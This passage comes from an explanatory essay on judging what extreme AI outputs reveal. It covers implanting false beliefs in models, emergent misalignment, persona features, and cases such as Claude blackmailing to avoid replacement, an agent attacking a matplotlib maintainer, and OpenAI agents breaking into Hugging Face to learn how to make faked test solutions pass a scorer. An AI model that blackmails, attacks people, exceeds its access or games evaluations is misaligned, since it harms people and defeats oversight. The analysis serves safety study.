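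The researchers tried three methods, mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The first was to state the claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude. The second was to directly edit the parts of the model associated with particular facts. The third was to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents, including news articles and textbooks, that presupposed the claim.

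They then gave the models tasks in which the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the cakes, a model might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Models given the claim in a prompt and models trained on the documents both used it in these tasks, though less when it was obviously false. Direct editing mostly failed to make models use the claim.

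Prompted models often abandoned the claim when the researchers challenged them. Document-trained models mostly kept it, although they gave up some obviously false claims. In one test, the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, the model had to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, it had to defend itself over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions. Document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model that it was wrong.

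Longer reasoning didn't correct the false claims either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, maintained them about as consistently however much it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning noted that 350°F was common advice and considered both that and 450°F, but it still chose 450°F.

A screenshot of a prompted model recommending 450°F would look the same as one from a document-trained model, but when challenged, the prompted model would probably drop the claim and the document-trained model would probably defend it. The same goes for "I hate my users." Grok's posts in July 2025 resemble the prompted case, if xAI is right that they depended on a few lines of instructions. The document-trained models learned their false claims entirely from text written by another AI and still passed many of the tests, which is further evidence that a model can believe what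 it learns from text.

Whether a model keeps a claim when challenged doesn't prove whether it believes the claim. Telling a model to ignore what it was taught is an instruction, so a prompted model that drops its claim may just be obeying the newer instruction. And someone who really believed that cakes bake at 450°F ought to change her mind when shown good evidence against it. Slocum and colleagues count holding to a claim under challenge as a sign of deep belief, but it may sometimes be a sign of stubbornness. They found that models rarely reversed a conclusion once they had reached it in their reasoning, whether it was true or false.

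Some models were also inconsistent. One trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this model partly fits the profile of a believer. Slocum and colleagues tested only separate factual claims and did not try to teach a model that it hated its users. They say that their results may not extend to values.

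### Whether internal signals match the words

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models represented the implanted claims as true. They trained an ordinary probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened in both the document-trained models and the prompted ones, even though the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. So a probe that marks a hostile sentence as true doesn't show that the model would keep asserting it when challenged.

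They then ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then tested whether a probe trained on 59 of these 60 topics could classify the remaining one. The table shows how well such probes detected false claims that models had learned from documents.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
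|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| False on closer inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Plausible, about events the model had read about | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Plausible, about events after its training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

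Models therefore seem to absorb a false claim most completely when little in their earlier training contradicts it. The false claims that the probe could detect are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues point out that the probe may have responded to quirks of the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. If so, its results wouldn't mean the model disbelieved the claims. The probe also responded to signals associated with hypothetical scenarios, which may mean the model stored some of the claims as suppositions.

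Even when a model has an accurate internal estimate, its words may not convey it. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, readers can't tell that 15 are wrong. "I hate my users" is also a flat statement, and its wording doesn't show how strongly anything inside the model supported it.

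### Opinion questionnaires

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began giving chatbots the questionnaires people take to find out where they stand politically. The models' answers often changed with the wording of the question or the order of the options, and many readers concluded that models have no opinions.

Part of the trouble was the format. Early chatbots often declined to give political opinions, so researchers made them pick an option, usually by its letter. The choice then depended on the position of the options as well as on their content. Suppose a model leans towards "agree" by an amount b because of the content, and towards whichever option comes first by an amount s. Then

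P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b ± s))

with a plus sign when "agree" comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. If b is 0.2 and s is 1, the model agrees 77% of the time in one order and 31% in the other. If b is 3, the figures are 98% and 88%. The same pull towards the first option can therefore reverse a model's answer about taxes and leave its answer about the capital of France almost unchanged.

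Khan and colleagues' 2025 tests found that reordering the options still changed newer models' answers. Models' opinions may well behave like the choices that Trhlik and colleagues studied in 2026, some of which were firm while others depended on the format.

If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, that is good evidence that it has no settled view on that question, but poor evidence that it has no views at all. People with no opinion on a tariff also tend to be swayed by how a pollster words the question. A model that said it hated its users when asked one way and liked them when asked another would have failed a basic test of believing either claim, but it might still believe other things, such as that Paris is in France.

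### Harm and information without belief

If the model that wrote "I hate my users" failed all of these tests, we would have less reason to expect hostility in its other conversations. The sentence could still do damage, though. Some readers sided with MJ Rathbun against Shambaugh, and their opinion of Shambaugh didn't depend on whether any model believed the accusations.

A model's own words also stay in its context, so after a line such as "I hate my users", a hostile act becomes a more likely continuation. An agent with access to the user's files might then delete them, whether or not the line reflected a belief.

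The sentence may also be a sign of a fault in the training or the instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot without a fault writes it in one conversation in a million, and one with a bad reward or a leftover instruction writes it in one in a thousand. If the developer sees it in a single conversation picked at random, the odds that the chatbot is faulty rise 1,000-fold. A viral screenshot is much weaker evidence because it wasn't picked at random, so the developer would need to search the logs to find out how often the sentence had appeared.

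## Evidence that would separate the explanations

A developer who searches the logs and finds "I hate my users" a thousand times knows that the sentence was not a fluke, but not where it came from or whether it expresses anything. To find out, someone has to change one thing for which the explanations predict different results, then check whether the sentence becomes rarer.

The table gives eight tests and the result each explanation predicts. Within a row, asterisks mark explanations that predict the same result, so the test can't separate them. "Expresses nothing" means that the output reflects neither a preference nor a belief.

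| Test | Training text caused it | Reward caused it | It expresses a preference | It expresses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the base model | Already common | Rare | Either result* | Either result* |
| Compare checkpoints through reward training | Flat or falling | Rising | Either result* | Either result* |
| Retrain without a class of text | Falls | Little change | Either result* | Either result* |
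| Retrain without a reward | Little change | Falls | Either result* | Either result* |
| Change the AI's name or the framing | Changes* | Changes, if the reward applied under one name or framing* | Holds | Changes* |
| Reword the question | Either result* | Either result* | Holds | Often changes |
| Attach a cost | Either result* | Either result* | Falls gradually as the cost rises | No orderly relation to the cost |
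| Inspect internal representations | Pattern already in the base model | Pattern grows during reward training | Pattern guides choices on many tasks | Pattern tied to one wording or genre |

Some of these predictions are less certain than they seem. Removing a class of text might also reduce a behaviour that reward made common, because reward can only strengthen what a model already sometimes writes. Results can also depend on when the model is tested. Tice and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect that different training text had on their models' personality traits, so a researcher who tested only the finished models might have concluded that the text had little effect.

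Anthropic's experiments with a changed name and new stories, OpenAI's goblin audit, and the studies of whether models' choices are consistent each addressed only one or two rows of the table.

### Working out the odds

Suppose a chatbot has started writing boastful manifestos, and we think at first that training text and reward are equally likely to be the cause. We sample the base model and find that it writes them too, given a suitable opening. Suppose this result had an 80% chance if training text was the cause and a 20% chance if reward was. We multiply the odds by these chances:

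text : reward = (1 × 0.8) : (1 × 0.2) = 4 : 1

Next we compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and see that manifestos become more frequent during reward training. Suppose this had a 30% chance if text was the cause and a 90% chance if reward was. The odds become

text : reward = (4 × 0.3) : (1 × 0.9) = 4 : 3

Training text is still slightly more likely to be the cause, at about 57%. But neither explanation fits both results well, because each made one of them unlikely. The chance of seeing both results was 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, if training text was the cause, and 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, if reward was.

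A mixed explanation fits these results better than text or reward alone. If pretraining made the manifestos possible and reward then made them common, we'd expect the base model to write some and the rate to rise later. If we give those results chances of 80% and 90%, the chance of seeing both is 72%. If we had started with three equally likely explanations, the odds for text, reward and the mixture would now be 4:3:12, which puts the mixture at 63%. Even if we had thought the mixture half as likely as either of the others, it would now be the most likely of the three, at 46%.

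The numbers are invented, but the problem is common. Someone who considers only two explanations will choose one of them even when neither fits the evidence very well.

Testing these checkpoints doesn't help determine whether the manifestos express a lasting preference. Text and reward together could lead a model to write manifestos whether or not it has such a preference, so both results are equally likely in either case. If we began with even odds that the manifestos expressed a preference, the odds would still be even after the test, and more checkpoints of the same kind wouldn't change them.

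### What real checkpoints have shown

Researchers have done this kind of work most thoroughly on sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), base models already weigh sources differently depending on their credibility. Post-training made these differences larger but mostly kept their direction. The tendency to give up an answer when a user pushes back, however, came from post-training. Pretraining and post-training therefore each contributed part of what people call sycophancy.

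The researchers also ran the base models in a chat format and the finished models in a plain one. Changing the format neither created nor removed the behaviour. Without this check, a base model might seem to lack a behaviour only because its prompt was not formatted as a conversation.

A rise in a behaviour between two checkpoints does not show how the behaviour began. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measured how often a model from the open OLMo family gave harmful responses to requests framed as role-play. The rate was 39.3% before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 70.0% afterwards. Preference training made the problem worse, but the earlier checkpoint had already been trained on example dialogues, so the 39.3% can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

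Comparing only two checkpoints can also hide what happened between them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed a model from the OLMo 3 family through training in which automatic checks decided the reward. It looked for signs of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all seek things such as power or survival as a means to those goals. Outputs with these signs became more common early in reward training, then fell below their starting rate. Someone who stopped measuring early would have blamed the reward for the increase, and someone who compared only the endpoints might have credited it with an improvement. For a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, the paper compared only the endpoints, and the rate fell from 35.53% to 22.37%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this decline is not certain.

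A similar model may be a poor substitute when outsiders lack the right checkpoints. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages and found that a model's behaviour in pretraining predicted little about which questions it would later give way on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Models with similar average scores could give way on quite different questions.

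### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a mixed cause is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the coding examples contained none of this.

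*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

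As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The broad hostility then disappeared from their tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes them for a teacher is only being helpful. On their account, the hostility required both pretraining, which taught the model which traits tend to go together in people, and the coding examples, which led it to act like a malicious person.

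Later work by some of the same researchers shows that the hostility had not vanished completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and found that it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added a mention of preparing materials for a class, so that the same questions resembled the training examples, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the correction applies much more to GPT-4.1.

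Harmless data can hide the effect in a similar way. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, the model seemed safe on the standard questions, but when the researchers told it to put its answers in a Python template, 22.3% were misaligned. Another model learned from recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

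One of their experiments bears on Grok's posts in July 2025. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing it as a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it under other prompts. One of these closely matches two of the three lines that xAI blamed for the posts, those about giving offence and matching a post's tone. The model trained on insecure code was especially misaligned under this prompt. The ordinary GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned under it.

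This test comes close to comparing different models under the same instructions, which xAI's account did not do. It gives some support to the suspicion that something about Grok's model contributed. But the test used ordinary questions rather than threads full of extremist posts, and it left out the line about being engaging, so GPT-4.1 might have done worse under the conditions Grok faced.

### A villain inside the model

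If training brings out a character that the model already knew how to simulate, the model should contain some trace of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a trace in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o to give bad advice, each in one area such as health, law or car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needed money quickly. The ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while the copy trained to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

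The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then artificially strengthened each one and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a wartime pilot laughing about attacking crowds. Several of the others were active on sarcasm.

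Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the copies trained on bad data behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the behaviour. Weakening it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal advice.

The feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

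Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with rewards, by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example and can't describe a villain. The researchers suggest that training may have drawn on a representation already in the model. The reward caused the misalignment in this experiment, but the model had probably learned the villain's character from text.

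A reward model can develop the same fault. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained one on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labeled as better. On seven other subjects, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86.0% of pairs after the medical training and 97.3% after the financial training, up from 0%. A developer who tested such a reward model only on the subject with the bad labels would miss most of the problem.

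Anthropic's persona vectors are a simpler way to find a character inside a model. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model system prompts that told it to be evil or kind, and compared its internal activity under the two. If h is that activity, the vector is roughly

v = average h (evil prompt) − average h (kind prompt)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity makes the model act more evil, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Marks and colleagues report similar vectors for sycophancy and for a tendency to make things up. System prompts, examples in the context and further training can all push a model along the same vector, so the vector is useful for measuring how far a model has moved towards a character, but not for identifying what moved it. Marks and colleagues also describe an "Assistant Axis", which measures how much a model is acting as an assistant. This axis already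 exists in base models, and emotional conversations can push a finished model away from the Assistant end.

Nadaf used a related method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before giving it any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The difference in the model's activity between the two versions was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this shared pattern throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to a model that had received no harmful training raised misaligned answers from 0.0% to as much as 45.4%.

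The pattern therefore existed before the bad training and affected the outcome. But Nadaf found it in a model that had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that the pattern came from pretraining. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and may have removed its ability to represent a bad character. All the measurements come from one model, and copies of it trained on requested insecure code gave at least as many misaligned answers as copies trained on unrequested insecure code. The well-known control result therefore did not replicate in that model.

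### Objections to the villain

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that training on harmful examples turns the model into an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before that training to measure how similar each question was to the examples. The more similar the question, the more evil the answer after training. The correlation between distance from the examples and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This relationship disappeared when they told a model to play an evil character. They reason that an evil character should be evil whatever the subject, so the training must be doing something else.

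Rewriting bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction linked to misalignment was similar in models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on bad financial advice, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse.

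These results count heavily against a complete change of character. They are less of a problem for the view that a model learns when to play a character as well as which one to play. Dubiński and colleagues, whose models turned hostile only in contexts involving fish or Python, use the term "conditional personas". The term fits the results well, but it makes the persona account harder to refute, because a defender could propose another condition whenever the hostile persona didn't appear. The account would be more convincing if it predicted which questions would bring out that persona, as Li and colleagues' distance measure does.

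The change may also come partly from the loss of a good character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal features were weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening some of them made the models behave well again. But weakening many of these features in a normal model did little to make it misaligned, so their loss is unlikely to be the whole cause.

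Claims about curing emergent misalignment need similar care. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment down to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice, and the recovered model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model no longer resisted bad training.

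*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models can have similar overall rates of misalignment but behave badly in different ways. Wang and colleagues also found that their code-trained models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while their advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Anyone testing whether a cause produced a particular kind of extreme output should therefore count that kind separately.

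Emergent misalignment shows that a model can become hostile without anyone rewarding or requesting hostility. It is a possible explanation for a viral output only if there is some sign that the model had the kind of narrow training that causes it. The hostile answers may also fail the tests for a preference, since a request to write in Python can make them appear or disappear.

### Asking the model why

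A model's own explanation of why it wrote something doesn't settle the question, because the explanation is also generated text, and a plausible one may be likely whether or not it is true. Asking the model is the easiest test, and people often post the reply as if it were conclusive.

A model is an especially unreliable source on its own training, because an ordinary conversation contains no information about which documents it learned from or which reward made a sentence more likely. If it says that it was trained to seek attention, it may be repeating an article about chatbots. It is more likely to be right about causes in its context, such as a rude message, because it has access to that text.

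Models can give false accounts of their own actions. Marks and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have made mistakes while using it. The model has no laptop and was probably describing what a human programmer would have done.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is not always a reliable guide either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, it had already confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, but its answer still began with "No". Marks and colleagues suspect that the model has a strong bias towards answering no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, though no such bias was mentioned in its reasoning.

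Stated reasoning can still contain useful evidence. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona". Models rewarded for correct answers mentioned such characters on far fewer prompts. These mentions fit what the researchers found inside GPT-4o, a different model, which is a good reason to take them seriously. Without that finding, they might have been only part of the role the model was playing.

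*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help people or other models predict what it will do. In the OLMo 3 family, the explanations became more helpful over post-training as a whole. The study's score for how much they helped peaked at 34.3%, in the largest reasoning model after extended reward training. Training on ordinary assistant dialogues lowered the score at one stage. The researchers caution that other model families may differ.

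An explanation can help us predict behaviour without identifying its cause. If a man says he always orders fish because it is healthy, we can predict what he will order next week, even if he really orders it because his father did. Suppose an agent attacks maintainers in 30% of trials and says it does so because they were rude. We can test this explanation by rewriting the maintainers' refusals politely and running the trials again. If the agent still attacks in 28% of them, rudeness was not the main reason. If the rate drops to 3%, the agent named a real cause, though another model reading the same conversation might have guessed it too. We could credit the agent with special insight into itself only if its explanations predicted its behaviour better than the other model's did.

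### Who can run the tests

Anyone who can use a model can reword a question, change the AI's name, rewrite a thriller-like scenario as a maintenance log, or attach a penalty to an answer. They can also check a model's explanation of itself by removing the cause it named and asking again. These tests are easy to run and cover most of what bears on standing, but they require many repeated trials and access to the same version of the model, which companies may change or withdraw. On X, outsiders also can't see or control everything in Grok's context.

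Inspecting a model's internal activity requires its parameters, which are public for open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama. Comparing training stages also requires checkpoints from those stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists public checkpoints for OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and OLMo 3's developers have also published all of its training data. An outsider with enough computing power could retrain such a model without a particular class of text or reward, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

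Paying customers can sometimes train a company's model further, as Dubiński and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Such experiments show how further training can change a finished model, but not what effect the company's own training had.

Even with good access, finding an unknown fault is difficult. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the next piece of text before and after fine-tuning, to find words that fine-tuning had made more likely. The method found more than a third of the biases deliberately planted in models, without anyone knowing what to look for. The paper also describes an earlier exercise in which teams searched for 52 hidden biases in a reward model, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

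For Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, only the developer can sample the base model, compare saved checkpoints, look up which outputs a reward favoured or retrain without that reward. Outsiders rely on what the developer publishes. OpenAI published part of this evidence for the goblins, but xAI has published none for the posts about Hitler.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator could help more than any developer by releasing the agent's saved files and a record of which model wrote each message.

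## How to read a controversy produced by an AI

Most people who see an extreme output have only a screenshot or a headline, and can't run the tests that would explain it. They can still ask questions about it, and a reporter or an official can often get answers. Asking the easy questions first makes sense, because an early answer may make the rest unnecessary.

1. Who wrote it? A person may have typed the words, dictated them or forged the screenshot.
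2. What was the prompt? This includes the user's request, the operator's instructions and anything else in the model's context.
3. How many attempts were there? A sentence that appears once in ten tries tells us more about a model than one that appears once in a million.
4. Does it recur? If the output disappears when someone rewords the request, the wording was an important cause.
5. What did the model do, as well as say? Publishing an accusation can hurt someone whether or not the model meant it.
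6. Who gains from the explanation on offer? People with an interest in an explanation may still be right, but we should look for evidence that doesn't come from them.

### The apologies attributed to Grok

Around the start of 2026, people on X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. On December 28 it also posted a sexualised image of two young girls. Reuters then ran a headline beginning "Grok says safeguard lapses led to" such images. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, collects these and other examples.

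Grok apologized because a user asked it to, and it took whatever attitude each user requested. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok expressed deep regret and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. When someone else asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok told the people who were upset to "deal with it". Others had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

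Meanwhile, xAI had not apologised. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that a search of the company's accounts and Musk's found no acknowledgement of the problem. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". On January 3, X's safety account responded by blaming the users who had prompted Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8. Over the preceding nine days, Grok had produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period, according to The New York Times (2026). Readers who trusted the apology would have thought the company was sorry, when its official position was that its users were at fault.

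Before quoting a chatbot as a company's spokesman, a reporter needs to find out whether anyone with authority approved the words. The Present Age argues that Grok can't apologise because it isn't sentient. It is right that xAI had not apologised, but that doesn't depend on whether Grok is sentient. Reporters could fairly treat "Legacy Media Lies" as xAI's response because xAI had set up a program to answer them with it, though nobody thinks that program was sentient. A sentient employee who wrote an apology because a stranger asked for one would not be speaking for xAI.

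Grok's text could still have been useful as a lead. It gave a date and described an image, and a reporter could check both. But Grok had no obvious source of information about whether a failure in safeguards was the cause, or about what xAI was reviewing. Even careful reporters can treat a model's output as a confession. Ars Technica pointed out that a user had requested the apology, but also wrote that Grok had "admitted" producing the images.

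### The blackmail headlines

Someone who saw only the headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, would probably have assumed that the engineer existed. The article explains that the scenario was fictional. Testers had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and had built the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

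The figure most people remember is 96%, the highest blackmail rate in Anthropic's later tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives that rate for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The article rightly warns that 96% is not a real-world rate. If we ignore blackmail in other situations, the real-world rate would be

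P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

and the test measured only the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent session in ten million gives a model a threat, a secret and a way to use it. A model that then resorts to blackmail 96% of the time would do so about once in ten million sessions. That is very rare, but it would still mean 96 cases in a billion sessions. Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in actual use.

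Models from at least five developers resorted to blackmail in this scenario, so a mistake specific to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The companies' models may have learned from similar text, or the scenario may push almost any capable model towards blackmail.

When Anthropic published its explanation in May 2026, the headlines focused on fiction. Ars Technica's was *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), and The Next Web concluded that Claude had blackmailed the executive "because we wrote the script". An obvious objection is that this explanation shifts responsibility from the company that built Claude to novelists and people on Reddit.

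The objection applies more to the headlines than to what Anthropic published. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement in which the company called internet text the original source of the misbehaviour, but said that its own later training "wasn't making it worse—but it also wasn't making it better". Kutasov and colleagues also reported that when they reran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. Anthropic was therefore admitting that its safety training had not corrected the problem.

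Even if science fiction was a cause, Anthropic chose the training text and the training that followed. If a wall falls because it stands on soft clay, the clay is a cause, but the builder chose the site and dug the foundations. Saying "We wrote the script" spreads the blame across everyone who has written about robots, though hardly any of them could have prevented the result.

The Next Web says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for the behaviour, but that result comes from one set of tests and doesn't show that Anthropic has eliminated it. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. A reporter who writes that a company has fixed a behaviour should say which test its models passed.

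### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike the Claude models in those tests, MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a real person. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that it acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The agent's activity on GitHub supports the most likely of these. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours in. He also thinks the research appeared too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. This is good evidence that a program did the work, but weaker evidence that nobody told it what to do, since the operator could have messaged it at any time.

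The instructions the operator released don't mention Shambaugh, matplotlib or retaliation. The rules against being an asshole and leaking private material are followed by the line "everything else is fair game". People usually have to trick a model with elaborate prompts to make it behave badly, and Shambaugh found it remarkable that this file was so ordinary. If the file is genuine, it encouraged a quarrelsome character but did not order an attack.

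The operator admitted supervising the agent very little. They called the project a "social experiment" and said most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew criticism, they told it to "act more professional". They deny ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. They left the agent running for six days afterwards and have not explained why.

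The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out the word "not", because the line comes between two denials. Someone who quoted the line alone could easily be misled.

The operator benefits if people believe that the agent acted alone, and so might anyone who wants to present agents as more independent than they are. The agent even wrote a comment defending its operator, arguing that a boss who corrects a subordinate only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. In the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. A reporter should treat it like Grok's apology, as text that someone may find convenient and that nobody has to vouch for.

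We don't know how often the agent had its code rejected without attacking anyone. Shambaugh found no other attacks, and he has published the agent's GitHub activity, so a researcher could count the earlier rejections.

Ars Technica's coverage of the case shows that the first question also applies to journalism. The site attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, then admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs, and he suspects that a chatbot invented the quotations when it could not read the page.

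### Imitated threats and real damage

One commenter told Shambaugh that he was arguing with a piece of software and that there was "NO ONE THERE". Another replied that the damage could still be real, and it was, since some readers believed the accusations. Similarly, a real executive who received Claude's blackmail message would have faced the same threat whether the model was following a story or trying to preserve itself.

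The first commenter may still have been right about the agent. But people who treat every outburst as a sign of a hidden will often mispredict what happens next. Someone who thought MJ Rathbun held a grudge would have expected more attacks on Shambaugh, but none came. They might also blame the agent and overlook the person who told it not to ask for help.

People who dismiss an output as mere imitation make a different mistake by ignoring what the model might do in future. If a familiar kind of story led a model to make a threat, the model may make another when it meets a similar story, and it may have more access next time. If imitation explains the output, we should therefore ask which situations would trigger the behaviour and what the model could do in them.

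### Finding a motive in the records

A model's account of its motives is unreliable, but agents that work for several days leave records that investigators can compare with what the agents did. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that about 1,200 agents had used, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

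The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. This is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. By the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they did not need to steal them. They had also read the paper describing the test, and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag without using the specified weakness.

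Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have passed simply by submitting the flags.

Both the agents' actions and their stated reasons support this conclusion. If they had only wanted the answers, they could have stopped once they had the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look honest. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

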